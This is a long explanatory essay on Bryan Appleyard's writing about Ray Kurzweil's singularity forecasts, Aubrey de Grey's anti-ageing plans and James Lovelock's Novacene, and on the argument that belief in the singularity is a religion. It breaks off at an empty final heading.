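# Bryan Appleyard on Ray Kurzweil and the singularity

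## Appleyard, Kurzweil and what was published

Bryan Appleyard is a British journalist and author, long associated with The Sunday Times, who has written repeatedly about people who expect machines to surpass, merge with or succeed human beings. The most prominent is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that a "singularity" will follow in 2045, when self-improving machine intelligence will change human life in ways that cannot be predicted. Appleyard regards this as a religious belief presented in technical terms and expects the forecasts to fail. He made that case most directly in two magazine essays published in 2014. He gives the views of such forecasters more space in two of his books, one on the science of living longer and one written with the scientist James Lovelock.

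Appleyard was born in Manchester in 1951 and went to King's College, Cambridge. He worked at The Times and freelanced for British and American papers. The British Press Awards have named him Feature Writer of the Year three times, and also Interviewer of the Year. He argued about science in *Understanding the Present: Science and the Soul of Modern Man*, which Picador published in May 1992. Hacking's review for the London Review of Books, *His Father The Engineer*, began with the widespread distrust of science and technology in the prosperous English-speaking countries. Appleyard published a book on genetics in 1999 and one on aliens in 2005. He writes about science as an outsider. Connor (2007), in a hostile review for The Independent titled *How to Live Forever or Die Trying, by Bryan Appleyard*, says that Appleyard describes himself as unqualified to assess the science of ageing research,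 although the book is largely about it.

### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil made his name as an engineer. *Kurzweil, Ray*, a profile on the business writer Tom Peters's website, lists him as principal developer of the first software that could read print in any typeface, the first machine that read print aloud for blind people, and the first large-vocabulary speech recognition on the market. He also built a synthesizer, the Kurzweil 250, after the musician Stevie Wonder challenged him to imitate acoustic orchestral instruments. His forecasting grew out of this work. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he tracked trends in computing to avoid research that the available hardware could not support. In the mid-1980s he noticed that the price of computing power was falling even faster than implied by Moore's law, the electronics industry's rule of thumb.

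The questions and answers that accompany Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set out the forecast. He estimated that a machine needs about 10<sup>16</sup> (ten quadrillion) calculations per second to do the work of every region of the brain. Supercomputers at the time performed 10<sup>14</sup>. He expected them to reach 10<sup>16</sup> around 2010, and he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power by 2020. Software was the harder part. The resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, researchers had already modelled about two dozen brain regions, and Kurzweil thought it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He forecast that the hardware and software together would produce human-level machine intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

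Sources describe Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 differently. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies such forecasts, links the date to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge exchanging written messages with it cannot tell it from a person. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a broader version that Kurzweil has often repeated, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could pass the Turing test and still fall well short of the broader claim, which includes physical work.

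Kurzweil treats human-level machine intelligence as a precursor to the singularity. A machine with access to its own design can improve it, and the improved machine can do the next redesign sooner. The singularity is the point at which technical progress becomes so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". He dates it to 2045 and expects the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The name compares the difficulty of seeing past this point to the impossibility of seeing past a black hole's event horizon. Kurzweil thinks people can still reason about life after 2045, as physicists do about the inside of black holes. The date is less certain than its precision suggests. AI Impacts traces it largely to an extrapolation from hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it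 would take to disrupt human society.

The word "unenhanced" matters because Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. He forecasts that robots the size of blood cells will first keep the body healthy, then work inside the brain, supplying virtual reality from within the nervous system and linking brains over the internet. He expects biological intelligence to stay roughly fixed while the machine part doubles every year, so that by the 2030s the machine part "will predominate". *Machines of Loving Grace* also has him describing 2045 as a billionfold gain that people achieve by "merging with the intelligence we have created".

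Kurzweil also made an older claim, that people would be able to upload their minds, copying them into a computer where they would continue. MIT Technology Review's *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000) already introduced him as a man who would explain how to scan a mind into a computer and live for ever. In the 2005 version, billions of tiny robots in the capillaries scan the brain from inside, and engineers can use the stored record to rebuild it or run it on better hardware. At 65 he told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview summarised in The Week's *The forever man*, that people would be able to do this by the 2040s, "the way we back up everything now that's digital". He also said that within 15 years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year, a threshold that its advocates call longevity escape velocity, and he planned to live until then.

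Human-level AI does not depend on uploading. When the questioner in 2005 suggested that engineers would "just copy a human brain into a supercomputer", Kurzweil preferred to say that studying the brain would reveal its methods, which would then join the toolkit for building machines.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases all these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology improves exponentially because each advance speeds up the next. In *The law of accelerating returns*, he contrasts two ways of forecasting. Forecasters who take the "intuitive linear" view assume that the present pace of change will continue, while those who take the "historical exponential" view assume that the pace will keep rising. Kurzweil thinks most experts take the linear view without noticing, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks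 like a straight line.

His favourite illustration is a walk of thirty steps. "If I take 30 steps exponentially, I get to a billion," he told the magazine in Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, whereas thirty ordinary steps get him to 30. In the ordinary walk each step adds one. In the other the distance doubles each time, so that after *n* steps the walker has reached 2<sup>*n*</sup>:

- after 5 steps, 32, against 5 for the ordinary walker
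- after 10 steps, 1,024
- after 20 steps, 1,048,576
- after 30 steps, 1,073,741,824, or about 1.07 billion.

The last step covers half of the total distance. Someone who watched only the first few steps would have little idea of what was coming, and Kurzweil believes most people are in this position.

Converting steps into years requires the doubling time. In 2005 Kurzweil put it at about a year for the price-performance, bandwidth and capacity of information technology, which gives a factor of a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. Computing power has doubled more slowly over the longer term. The New Republic reports that it has multiplied 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, which is about 54 doublings, or one every eighteen months. At that rate the thirty steps take 44 years instead of thirty, a difference that matters for a forecast that names a particular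 year.

Kurzweil also applies the law to the overall rate of technical change, which is much harder to measure and which he says doubles every decade. He concludes that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic works if one counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. It is less clear what a "year of progress" consists of.

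Kurzweil agrees that nobody can predict which company, product or technical standard will win, but he thinks the overall trend is predictable. He compares technology to a gas, in which the path of one molecule is unpredictable although the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole very reliably. He regards Moore's law, which is about computer chips, as only one case of his law, and he traces the price-performance of computing back over a century, to well before Gordon Moore's birth. His example from biology is that scientists took 14 years to sequence HIV and 31 days to sequence the SARS virus. None of this shows that more computation produces a mind, and Kurzweil conceded in 2005 that the argument had moved on from hardware, writing, "Now the controversy is focused on the algorithms."

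### What Appleyard wrote, and what it rests on

No accessible text of a Sunday Times interview with Kurzweil, or profile of him, by Appleyard has been found. *Best of 2005 Press Praise*, a long list on Kurzweil's website of his press coverage from 2000 to mid-2007, includes nothing by Appleyard, but the list is mostly American, so the omission proves little.

Kurzweil does appear in one sentence of "Waiting for the lights to go out", a long article on the end of progress that Appleyard published in The Sunday Times on 16 October 2005. A Minnesota mailing list reprinted it the next day, in Shove's *Progressive Calendar 10.17.05* (2005). The article draws on interviews, and its most striking source is Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre. Huebner counted the important innovations in a standard history of science and technology and divided the count by world population.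 He found that the rate peaked in 1873 and had since fallen to seven innovations per billion people per year, about the level of 1600. This is close to the opposite of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and Appleyard reports that "the influential scientist Ray Kurzweil" called Huebner's sample of innovations "arbitrary". Appleyard then says that Huebner had successfully answered his critics, but doesn't explain how.

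The decline Huebner describes depends heavily on counting innovations per person, because that rate can fall while the total rises. By the population figures in the same article, seven per billion people meant around 45 innovations a year in 2005, compared with three or four when the world held half a billion people. The article ends by arguing that people once had faith that the world would end and reason to think it would continue, whereas now they have faith in progress and reason to expect collapse. Idiolect's blog post *Faith in progress* (2005) picked up on this reversal.

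*How to Live Forever or Die Trying*, published in January 2007, is about the prospect of medical immortality, meaning freedom from death by ageing or disease but not by accident or violence. It too is based on conversations. In *Death, be not proud*, a review for The Spectator, Leith (2007) describes Appleyard talking to scientists and visiting one of them, the ageing researcher Tom Kirkwood. Kurzweil appears in the book, calling nature "dramatically suboptimal", but Leith does not say whether he made the remark to Appleyard or in print. Connor names Aubrey de Grey, a Cambridge computer scientist who wants to abolish ageing, as the book's principal focus.

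Appleyard published *The Brain Is Wider Than the Sky* in 2011. In an April 2013 blog post, *Vigilant against the post-human future*, he summed up the book as arguing that the digital world diminishes human abilities so that the digital versions will look equal or better. His review of *The New Digital Age* in that morning's Sunday Times prompted the post. The reviewed book is a set of predictions by Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Jared Cohen.

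Appleyard used the same book again a year later in *Hot gospellers in hoodies*, the first of his two essays that deal directly with Kurzweil. The New Statesman published it over four pages on 4 April 2014. By then Google had hired Kurzweil to work on machine learning and language processing, and Appleyard said he was surprised by the appointment. Appleyard, who had called Kurzweil an "influential scientist" in 2005, now called him "a religious fanatic". The essay criticises futurologists, Appleyard's word for people who forecast the technological future for the public, and also discusses the physicist Michio Kaku, the TED lectures, Google and neuroscience. It contains one interview, with Benjamin Bratton, a professor of visual arts in San Diego who had attacked TED from its own stage. Appleyard says he declined to review Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind* because it was "plainly silly",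 and he cites the philosopher Colin McGinn's scathing review instead.

The second essay, Appleyard's *The sheer stupidity of artificial intelligence* (2014), ran in The Spectator on 5 July. It is argument throughout, supported by a remark that Andrew Blake of Microsoft Research made at a Spectator event and some passages from the writer and technologist Jaron Lanier. Neither essay quotes Kurzweil on the singularity, and the Spectator piece's account of it differs from his. The piece describes a single superintelligent machine, far beyond the best human minds, that will arrive in about 2045 and either look after people or kill them. Kurzweil had written in 2005 that computers would stop being "discrete objects" and become a web running through bodies, brains and surroundings. Appleyard's version hardly mentions this merging, which is at the centre of Kurzweil's forecast.

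A third piece that summer, Appleyard's *The new Luddites* (2014), appeared in the New Statesman on 29 August and discussed the former digital prophets who had turned against technology. His next large work on the subject was *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence*, by James Lovelock "with Bryan Appleyard", which the Literary Review reviewed in July 2019. Five years after declaring that futurologists are almost always wrong, Appleyard had helped Lovelock, the originator of the Gaia hypothesis, write a forecast of an age in which electronic beings become the leading intelligence on Earth.

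## How he portrayed the people he interviewed

Appleyard treats these people more gently when he reports on them than when he argues against them. His 2014 essays attack futurologists as a class, whereas *How to Live Forever or Die Trying* (2007) lets people with equally ambitious hopes explain themselves. Leith expected jokes about mad scientists and freezers full of body parts, but found a "serious, frightening, at times brilliant book".

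Kurzweil is one of several people in the book who regard death as a fault to fix. Bruce Klein of the Immortality Institute wants to conquer "the blight of involuntary death", which he calls a silent tsunami. About 100,000 people die every day, and Klein argues that if a wave killed them, everyone else would try to stop it. The gerontologist Faragher (2015), in *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, dismisses talk of immortality but makes a related point. He imagines a country where everyone has scurvy and people call it natural. Few of their scientists would look for a cure, even though orange juice would work.

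Aubrey de Grey had the most detailed plan. Other researchers hoped to slow ageing with drugs that imitate the effects of a very low-calorie diet, which might lengthen human life by about 20 per cent. De Grey wanted to repair the damage instead (*Escape Velocity*, 2004). He sorted the damage that builds up in ageing cells and tissues into seven categories, proposed a therapy for each, and called the programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. A drug that slows damage does little for someone who is already old, but doctors could repair damage repeatedly. Appleyard compares this to keeping an old car on the road by replacing its worn parts, and argues that anyone who thinks people are different must believe there is something special about them. Connor replied that people are special because every cell is vastly more complex than a car, the body has billions of them,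 and a single one can turn cancerous and kill the whole body.

### Escape velocity

De Grey's first treatments would only have to keep people alive until better ones arrived, which is the idea behind longevity escape velocity. Leith was 46 when he reviewed the book and could expect to live another 34 years, to 80. Each passing year takes one year off that remainder, and medical progress adds part of it back. The table follows a man in his position at two invented rates of progress.

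*Illustration: years of life remaining to a man of 46 who can expect to reach 80*

| Years from now | If life expectancy rises by 0.2 years a year | If it rises by 1.0 years a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34 |
| 10 | 26 | 34 |
| 20 | 18 | 34 |
| 30 | 10 | 34 |
| 40 | 2 | 34 |

At the slower rate, his remaining life expectancy falls by 0.8 of a year annually, so he dies of old age at 88, having gained more than eight years. At the faster rate, he always has 34 years left. Leith summarised the idea as life expectancy rising "in step with time itself", which fits only the right-hand column. Ordinary medical progress, even when steady, resembles the middle column.

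De Grey expressed the threshold as a fall in death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10 per cent a year, a person would face roughly the same risk at 81 as at 80. De Grey complained that the economists whose book he was reviewing had not considered falls of more than 2 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, a death rate takes 34 years to halve, compared with less than seven at 10 per cent.

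He thought a first round of repairs might add 30 per cent to healthy life. That would give recipients about 20 extra years, in which researchers could develop a second round, and so on indefinitely. If so, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The argument depends on researchers continuing to make such advances and, as Faragher objects, impressive discoveries today do not guarantee more tomorrow.

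De Grey was more careful about dates than his reputation suggests. He put effective human treatments at least 25 years away and possibly 100. He expected a breakthrough in mice within ten years if funders provided about $100 million a year. The breakthrough would be to treble the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through their normal lives, so that a two-year-old mouse due to die at three would live to five. When Faragher surveyed the field in 2015, he offered as a proof of principle the drug rapamycin, which lengthened the lives of mice by about 20 per cent.

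### Living for 1,200 years

Appleyard speaks only of medical immortality because people who reached escape velocity could still die in accidents. The ageing researcher Steven Austad calculated that people would live for 1,200 years on average if they kept the death rate of 11-year-olds for ever. People are least likely to die at that age, when they have survived early childhood and their bodies have not begun to wear out.

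When the yearly risk of death never changes, the average lifespan in years is one divided by that risk, so Austad's estimate implies a risk of about 1 in 1,200 a year. At that risk, about 8 per cent of people would die in their first hundred years and half within about 830, while more than a third would outlive the average.

Austad's long-lived people are not quite medically immortal, because 11-year-olds do sometimes die of disease. Faragher would call them "non-ageing". Some animals, including the hydra and the clam *Arctica islandica*, are also non-ageing. Their risk of death stays roughly level from year to year, but their bodies can still fail from within. Faragher thinks this is the most biology could deliver, even centuries from now, and that medical immortality will never be possible.

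Appleyard thought medicine might be able to treat ageing because of Tom Kirkwood's work. Most wild animals die young, from predators and other outside causes. Natural selection therefore does little to favour bodies that last into old age, but it doesn't favour bodies that are programmed to die either. On this view, cells fail because accidents accumulate. "We do not die, we are killed," Appleyard writes, and this "changes everything" because people can try to prevent accidents.

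Even so, Appleyard doubts that anyone should want such long lives. He pictures a retirement home whose ancient residents look about 28, "sitting in plastic armchairs, staring vacantly at nothing in particular". He wonders whether someone who had lived for a thousand years would still be the same person as at the start. He also worries that the old would end up owning nearly everything and the young could not compete, since at 3 per cent interest £1,000 grows to about £4,400 in 50 years and about £7 million in 300. He says the developed world already has "a major death shortage", and that a larger population would put more strain on the environment. Even 20 years in prison might not deter a criminal who expected to live for centuries.

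His last objection is moral. Billions of people have lived and died, so he asks, "why should I in particular be immortal?" He finds "a deep and absolutely unavoidable selfishness" in wanting to be. This argument is weaker than the practical ones because it would apply equally to any treatment that earlier generations lacked.

### Too credulous, or too hostile?

Reviewers disagreed about which side Appleyard was on. Waugh, in *On and On and On*, praised a "phenomenally interesting account of the immortality industry", and Leith thought Appleyard summarised the science well. Connor, The Independent's science editor, thought he had too readily believed the science. Faragher counts him as an opponent of ageing research, alongside the bioethicist Leon Kass, and worries that such views discourage governments from funding it. Connor and Faragher can both be right, because Connor objects to what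 Appleyard thought possible and Faragher to what he thought desirable.

Connor's best evidence is a letter from November 2005, more than a year before the book came out. In *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005), 28 scientists rejected de Grey's programme. Connor quotes their view that plans to engineer the body against ageing indefinitely do not have "the remotest chance of success", and their warning that laypeople may be impressed by "advocates whose style they like". The signatories included Austad and Kirkwood, the two researchers whose ideas do most to make a very long life sound plausible in Leith's account of the book. Both had therefore publicly dismissed the best-known plan for achieving one. Austad's figure of 1,200 years was calculated for a hypothetical population, but a reader could easily take it for a lifespan people might actually reach.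 Connor also says that Appleyard gives de Grey far more prominence than his standing among gerontologists justifies, yet sums up his ideas in less than two of the book's 307 pages.

De Grey answered the letter in the same journal. The scientists had complained that none of his proposed treatments had been shown to extend any organism's life on its own. In *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* (de Grey, 2005), he replied that Henry Ford never warned customers that the separate parts of a car stay where they are when someone pours burning petrol on them. The comparison shows why a plan could work even if its parts do not work when tested singly, but it gives no reason to think the plan will work, and Ford had a complete car to show people. De Grey made a better point about the signatories' knowledge of his work. He said that none of them had attended his recent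 conference, whereas many of the equally eminent scientists who had declined to sign had done so. He was frank about courting the press, and offered "no apology for using media interest" when so many lives were at stake. His critics feared the kind of attention he wanted, such as a sympathetic book by a well-known journalist.

The argument continued after the letter. MIT Technology Review held a contest to refute SENS, and its judges decided in 2006 that no entry had succeeded. Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, objected that the judges were not experts and that the plan had "extreme technical deficiencies". Part of the plan has since fared better than Connor's word "laughing-stock" suggests. One kind of damage de Grey wanted to repair was the build-up of harmful cells that no longer divide. Faragher, who places de Grey on the scientific fringe, reports that removing such cells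 from mice improved their health. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, a paper from 2025, treats SENS as one of two particularly relevant frameworks for the many causes of ageing. Appleyard was therefore reasonable to take the idea of repair seriously in 2007, but he should have told his readers more about how few specialists believed in thousand-year lives.

### Lovelock's Novacene

Appleyard's warmest portraits are of James Lovelock, who was a friend. Lovelock, an independent scientist and inventor, proposed in the 1970s that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. He called the system Gaia. To show how it could work without anyone in charge, he and Andrew Watson devised a computer model of a planet where only black and white daisies grow. When its sun grows hotter, the white daisies spread and cool the planet by reflecting light. When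 the planet gets too cold, the black daisies spread and warm it.

*Novacene* (2019) extends this idea to artificial intelligence. Lovelock calls the coming electronic beings cyborgs. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book, he uses the word in its original sense of a self-sufficient organism made from engineered materials, rather than a part-human machine. He expects people to build the first cyborgs, which will then design their successors and evolve by natural selection. He predicts that they will become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than humans, and will see people much as people see plants. Lovelock expects these machines to succeed human beings, whereas Kurzweil expects human beings to merge with them.

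Lovelock is cheerful about this because he thinks the cyborgs will need living things. The Sun is slowly getting hotter, and electronic beings, like organic ones, cannot survive on an overheated planet. Plants and ocean life help to keep the Earth cool. In a portrait of Lovelock that the New Zealand Herald reprinted, Appleyard gives Lovelock's example of a conifer on a hot day, which stays cooler than a nearby slate roof because it evaporates water. Intelligent machines would therefore look after Gaia for their own sake, and humans with it. "We would be maintained, tolerated because of the useful things we do," Lovelock says. He made the same case to another interviewer in Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, saying he saw no need for people and cyborgs to fight.

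Lovelock's argument gives cyborgs a much stronger reason to protect trees than people. Forests and algae cool the planet, but humans have lately been warming it, and he does not explain what useful things only humans could do. He also says that the cyborgs will need organic life "initially at least". According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he expects them to use other kinds of geoengineering too, and if those worked well enough, the cyborgs might need living things less. Even if humans survived, they might not be free, since Lovelock imagines cyborg scientists exhibiting live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

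Appleyard raises none of these difficulties in the Herald article. He opens by stating flatly that "Cyborgs will rule the world by the end of this century", and attributes this to Lovelock only in the second paragraph. He quotes nobody else on the forecast. He does say of Lovelock that "he's an old friend and I helped him finish his new book", but adds that he doesn't think he is biased. Gribbin, in *When Computers Rule the World*, also declared a friendship with Lovelock, of several decades, before calling *Novacene* as important as anything Lovelock had written.

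The Herald article dates from shortly before Lovelock's hundredth birthday on 26 July 2019. It probably appeared first in The Times. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, a longer portrait for the magazine Noema in 2020, Appleyard credits The Times as the source of a remark by Lovelock about nuclear power that appears word for word in the Herald article. He may have meant its sister paper, The Sunday Times.

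The Noema portrait gives the fullest account of how the book came about. Lovelock had sent in 55,000 words so strange that they baffled his publisher, who passed them to Appleyard. Appleyard's first thought was "Is he deranged?", as it had been when they met in 1988, soon followed by "Ah, I see!" He spent three months shortening, clarifying and reorganising the text, and added some poetry. He was editing Lovelock's ideas, though The Spectator later called him the book's co-writer.

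Appleyard plainly believes in Gaia. He says in his own voice that people must submit to it, and when he quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith calling it "an evil religion", he concludes that the scientific establishment felt threatened. He himself makes much the same accusation as Maynard Smith, but against Kurzweil's ideas. He is less committed to Lovelock's forecast about cyborgs. His summary in Noema goes several sentences without attributing the claims to Lovelock, but he introduces it as the book's "core argument" and never says that he expects the forecast to come true. In *A tribute to my friend James Lovelock* (2022), he wrote only that Lovelock had "suggested" that cyborgs could save people from global warming. He added that Lovelock had grown gloomier towards the end, appalled by the failure to cut carbon emissions and afraid that population growth would lead to mass starvation.

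## The argument that the singularity is a religion

Twice in 2014, Appleyard accused Kurzweil of founding a religion, an accusation he never made against Lovelock, who also forecast the rule of machines. In April, in the New Statesman, he called Kurzweil's belief system "structurally identical" to that of the American preachers who warn of the Rapture, the moment when, some Protestants believe, God will soon take the saved up to heaven and leave everyone else to a time of suffering called the Tribulation. In July, in The Spectator, he changed "identical" to "similar", but he now thought that Silicon Valley as a whole was in the grip of a "religious mania" and worshipped a machine that nobody had built.

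Together, the essays list five similarities between the singularity and religion. Both predict an event that will happen soon, and Kurzweil gives the year. Both favour a chosen group, which for Kurzweil is the people who create the machine. Both offer an escape from death, since the machine will cure every disease or let people upload themselves into it. Both have a prophet, and Kurzweil is the faith's Abraham or perhaps its John the Baptist. Both also have a creed. Appleyard takes the singularity's from the Terasem Movement, a group of transhumanists (people who want technology to carry humans beyond their biological limits), and it includes the lines "Death is optional. God is technological."

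The creed is the weakest of the five because it is Terasem's, not Kurzweil's. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes a later and clearer case of machine worship, in which Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, filed papers with the US tax authorities to register a church for the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Even so, we can learn little from his church about people who expect powerful machines but don't worship them.

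Appleyard missed a better likeness, the belief that the dead will rise, which First Things' *The Materialists' Rapture* includes in a longer list. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 58. Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's belongings and hopes to use technology to bring him back, as Kushner (2009) reported in *When Humans & Machines Merge* for Rolling Stone. Kurzweil has a similar plan in case he dies too early himself. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he will leave instructions for robots to sort through his possessions and scan his frozen body.

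The comparison was not new in 2014. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had already used the phrase "the Rapture for geeks", as First Things' *Singularity Watch* noted. Kurzweil had also encouraged the comparison by posing for a photograph in *The Singularity Is Near* wearing a sandwich board, like a street preacher announcing the end of the world. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, the transhumanist writer Cannon (2014) thinks Kurzweil became famous as a thinker only after he adopted religious language, as in the title *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Cannon takes this as evidence that religion is evolving rather than dying out, and doesn't mean it as a criticism.

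### Lanier and Bratton

Appleyard cites two people in support of the comparison. One is the technologist Jaron Lanier, who wrote in a New York Times op-ed in August 2010 that "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture" was emerging. The sentences before that line, which *What Hath AI Wrought?* (2010) reproduces, make a narrower point about people who hope to live on inside a computer. Lanier wrote that no instrument can detect a soul or confirm that a copied person is conscious, so all beliefs on the subject depend on faith. In another passage, which appears in *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010), he suggested as a motive that computer scientists are as terrified by the human condition as anyone else and want an answer to death.

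Kurzweil accepts Lanier's premise. In *Ray Kurzweil* (2009), an interview with the transhumanist magazine h+, he said that nobody could build a "Consciousness Detector". He had already written in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to an earlier Lanier essay, that there is "a critical role for philosophy, which we sometimes call religion" because science cannot settle such questions. So by Kurzweil's own account, a person who uploads in the hope of surviving takes it on trust that the upload will be conscious. The forecast of human-level machines does not require that trust, because a machine could do all of a person's work whether or not it was conscious. Lanier's line therefore fits only uploading, though Appleyard applies it to the whole singularity.

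Appleyard's other source is Benjamin Bratton, the critic of TED, whom he interviewed. In American culture Bratton found "a positive and negative eschatology", meaning hopeful and fearful beliefs about the end of the world. He mentioned right-wing Christians obsessed with the Antichrist, and wondered whether the "messianic articulation of the future" was especially Californian. This may well explain why Kurzweil's story sounds familiar to American audiences, but it has no bearing on whether the story is true. Bratton does not mention Kurzweil by name in any of the remarks Appleyard quotes.

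### What the likeness can prove

Appleyard's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Belief in the singularity has the main features of belief in the Rapture.
2. A belief with those features is a faith, whatever its holders call it.
3. The believers hide this behind talk of exponential growth, which "the gullible might mistake for science".
4. There is therefore no good reason to expect the singularity.

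The argument depends almost entirely on the third step. If the case from exponential growth were sound, the likeness to the Rapture would matter little. Appleyard supports the third step independently of the first two, with the poor record of earlier forecasters and his doubt that faster chips lead to minds. The religious comparison then explains why people believe something he already considers unfounded. It can't show that the forecast is false, because people who hope for something may still be right that it will happen.

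The likeness can, however, give people less reason to take Kurzweil's word. If he would have predicted an end to death whatever the data showed, his prediction is not evidence. Some facts suggest that he would have. Kurzweil was born in February 1948, so he turns 81 in 2029, around when he expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity. Kushner found colleagues whispering about this convenient timing. *Transcendent Man*, a film about Kurzweil, shows him describing the "profoundly sad and lonely feelings" that come with thoughts of death, after which he goes back to thinking about how he won't die. *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite* (2011) includes this remark. In the same article, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired who had talked with Kurzweil at length, said that Kurzweil had no doubts and an answer to every objection. Kelly replied "Exactly" when asked whether that was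 faith in the traditional sense.

Anyone can check Kurzweil's extrapolations without trusting him, and his critics have motives too. He told ACM Ubiquity (2006), a computing magazine, that many of them want to defend the dignity of human intelligence and so look for reasons machines can't match it. Appleyard, who does want to defend human dignity, is open to this suspicion, but guesses about his motives or Kurzweil's don't show whether the singularity will happen in 2045.

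The comparison also leaves out some large differences. In Rapture belief, God acts and people can only prepare, whereas people would have to build the singularity and could decide not to. Kurzweil gives dates for many smaller steps, such as the price of a given amount of computing, so people could see his forecast fail long before 2045. In *Thought Experiments* (Asimov's Science Fiction, 2005), he told the novelist Cory Doctorow that the change would be "gradual, smooth", with many small steps adding up to a great leap rather than a single moment of transformation.

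Kurzweil also doesn't think that only a few will benefit. When Hochman (2016), in *the Playboy interview*, raised the complaint that rich people were paying to live longer, Kurzweil answered that mobile phones were once expensive and worked badly, and that by the time a technology works well, almost everyone can afford it. That may be too optimistic about medicine, but it is a claim about prices rather than about who deserves to be saved.

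### Kurzweil's answers to the charge

Kurzweil, de Grey and other advocates do not appear to have replied to Appleyard by name. Tech Monitor responded to his New Statesman essay and largely agreed with him. It added that many people still struggled to install new software, though machines were supposed to make them immortal in just over 30 years.

Other interviewers have put much the same charge to Kurzweil, and his answers have varied. When ACM Ubiquity asked whether he was a mystic, he called himself a "patternist", someone who thinks that matter in the right arrangement produces something greater than its parts. He denied working backwards from his conclusions, saying that he had begun by studying trends to time his inventions and that the larger forecasts had followed. This answer matters most because it contradicts Appleyard's third step. Kushner's profile complicates it. Kushner reports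 that Kurzweil had noticed as a student that computers were getting smaller and more powerful every year, but that he was looking for a way to bring his father back just after he left college, well before he forecast a singularity. That wish may have had no effect on the forecast.

In 2009 h+ magazine asked Kurzweil about the phrase "Rapture of the Nerds". He said that advanced technology always looks like magic beforehand, and that cave dwellers, if asked what they wanted, would have requested a bigger rock to keep animals out. He also said that his future was not a utopia because it would bring new dangers, and he saw "no purely technical solution" to an unfriendly AI. His answer addresses the charge that he is promising heaven, but not the charge that he is relying on faith.

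Kurzweil gave his bluntest reply in a 2011 e-mail for *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite*. He wrote that any comparison with religion was "incorrect", because religions rest on faith and his thesis rests on a scientific analysis of the history of technology. When Hochman asked him five years later whether technology was his religion, he did not say no. He said that religion arose before science to answer real questions, such as why we are here and where the dead go, and that people should now update the answers. So he accepts that his ideas address some of the same questions as religion and claims only to have a better method, though how good that method is depends on his forecasts.

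### Whether the idea diminishes people

Appleyard's moral objection would stand even if the forecasts came true. He isn't hostile to religion itself, which he calls a human constant that consoles people for how little they know. In The Spectator he objects that most traditional religions exalt humanity, while this one "seeks its destruction". In the New Statesman he borrows Bratton's word "anthrocidal", meaning deadly to human beings, and applies it both to the singularity and to neuroscientists who call the self an illusion.

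Appleyard thinks part of the damage is already happening. He cites Lanier's warning that people who speak of computers as if they were persons come to think of persons "more and more as computers". His example is Watson, the IBM machine that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which he says Lanier saw as nothing more than "a new phrase-based search engine". But Lanier was writing in 2010, before Watson's win, and the extract in *The first church of robotics* (2010) shows that he was imagining how IBM might have announced its new machine without the theatrics. His point was about publicity, and Appleyard turns it into a verdict on what the machine could do. The worry about language is still sound, because a machine can seem to equal people without improving if they lower their idea of what thinking is.

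Kurzweil told Kushner that "a person is a software program" with no backup, which supports this objection better than anything Appleyard quotes. But he was talking about the loss of his father, and he told Hochman that every death is a loss like the burning of the library of Alexandria. These remarks are hard to read as contempt for human beings. Kurzweil thinks people who merge with machines will remain human, because going beyond limits is what makes people human. Appleyard would presumably disagree, but he hardly mentions merging, so he never explains why.

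Appleyard also thinks the faith matters because its followers are powerful. He quotes Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who said that a law can't be right if it is 50 years old and suggested setting aside a small part of the world for innovation without regulation. Peter Thiel, the founder of PayPal, wanted to build floating cities in international waters. These are political opinions, not about the singularity, and Appleyard admits that such people may not be "conscious Singularity believers". He could have shown a closer connection, since Page had helped to establish Singularity University and Thiel had founded the annual Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Tyler Emerson.

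In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier explains more clearly how such a belief could serve the powerful. He imagines labourers who are told they are building pyramids for a god when they are working for an elite. Similarly, he argues, translators supply the examples that translation software needs and are told they are "helping the AI", while whoever runs the computers gets the money.

### Those who fear the machine

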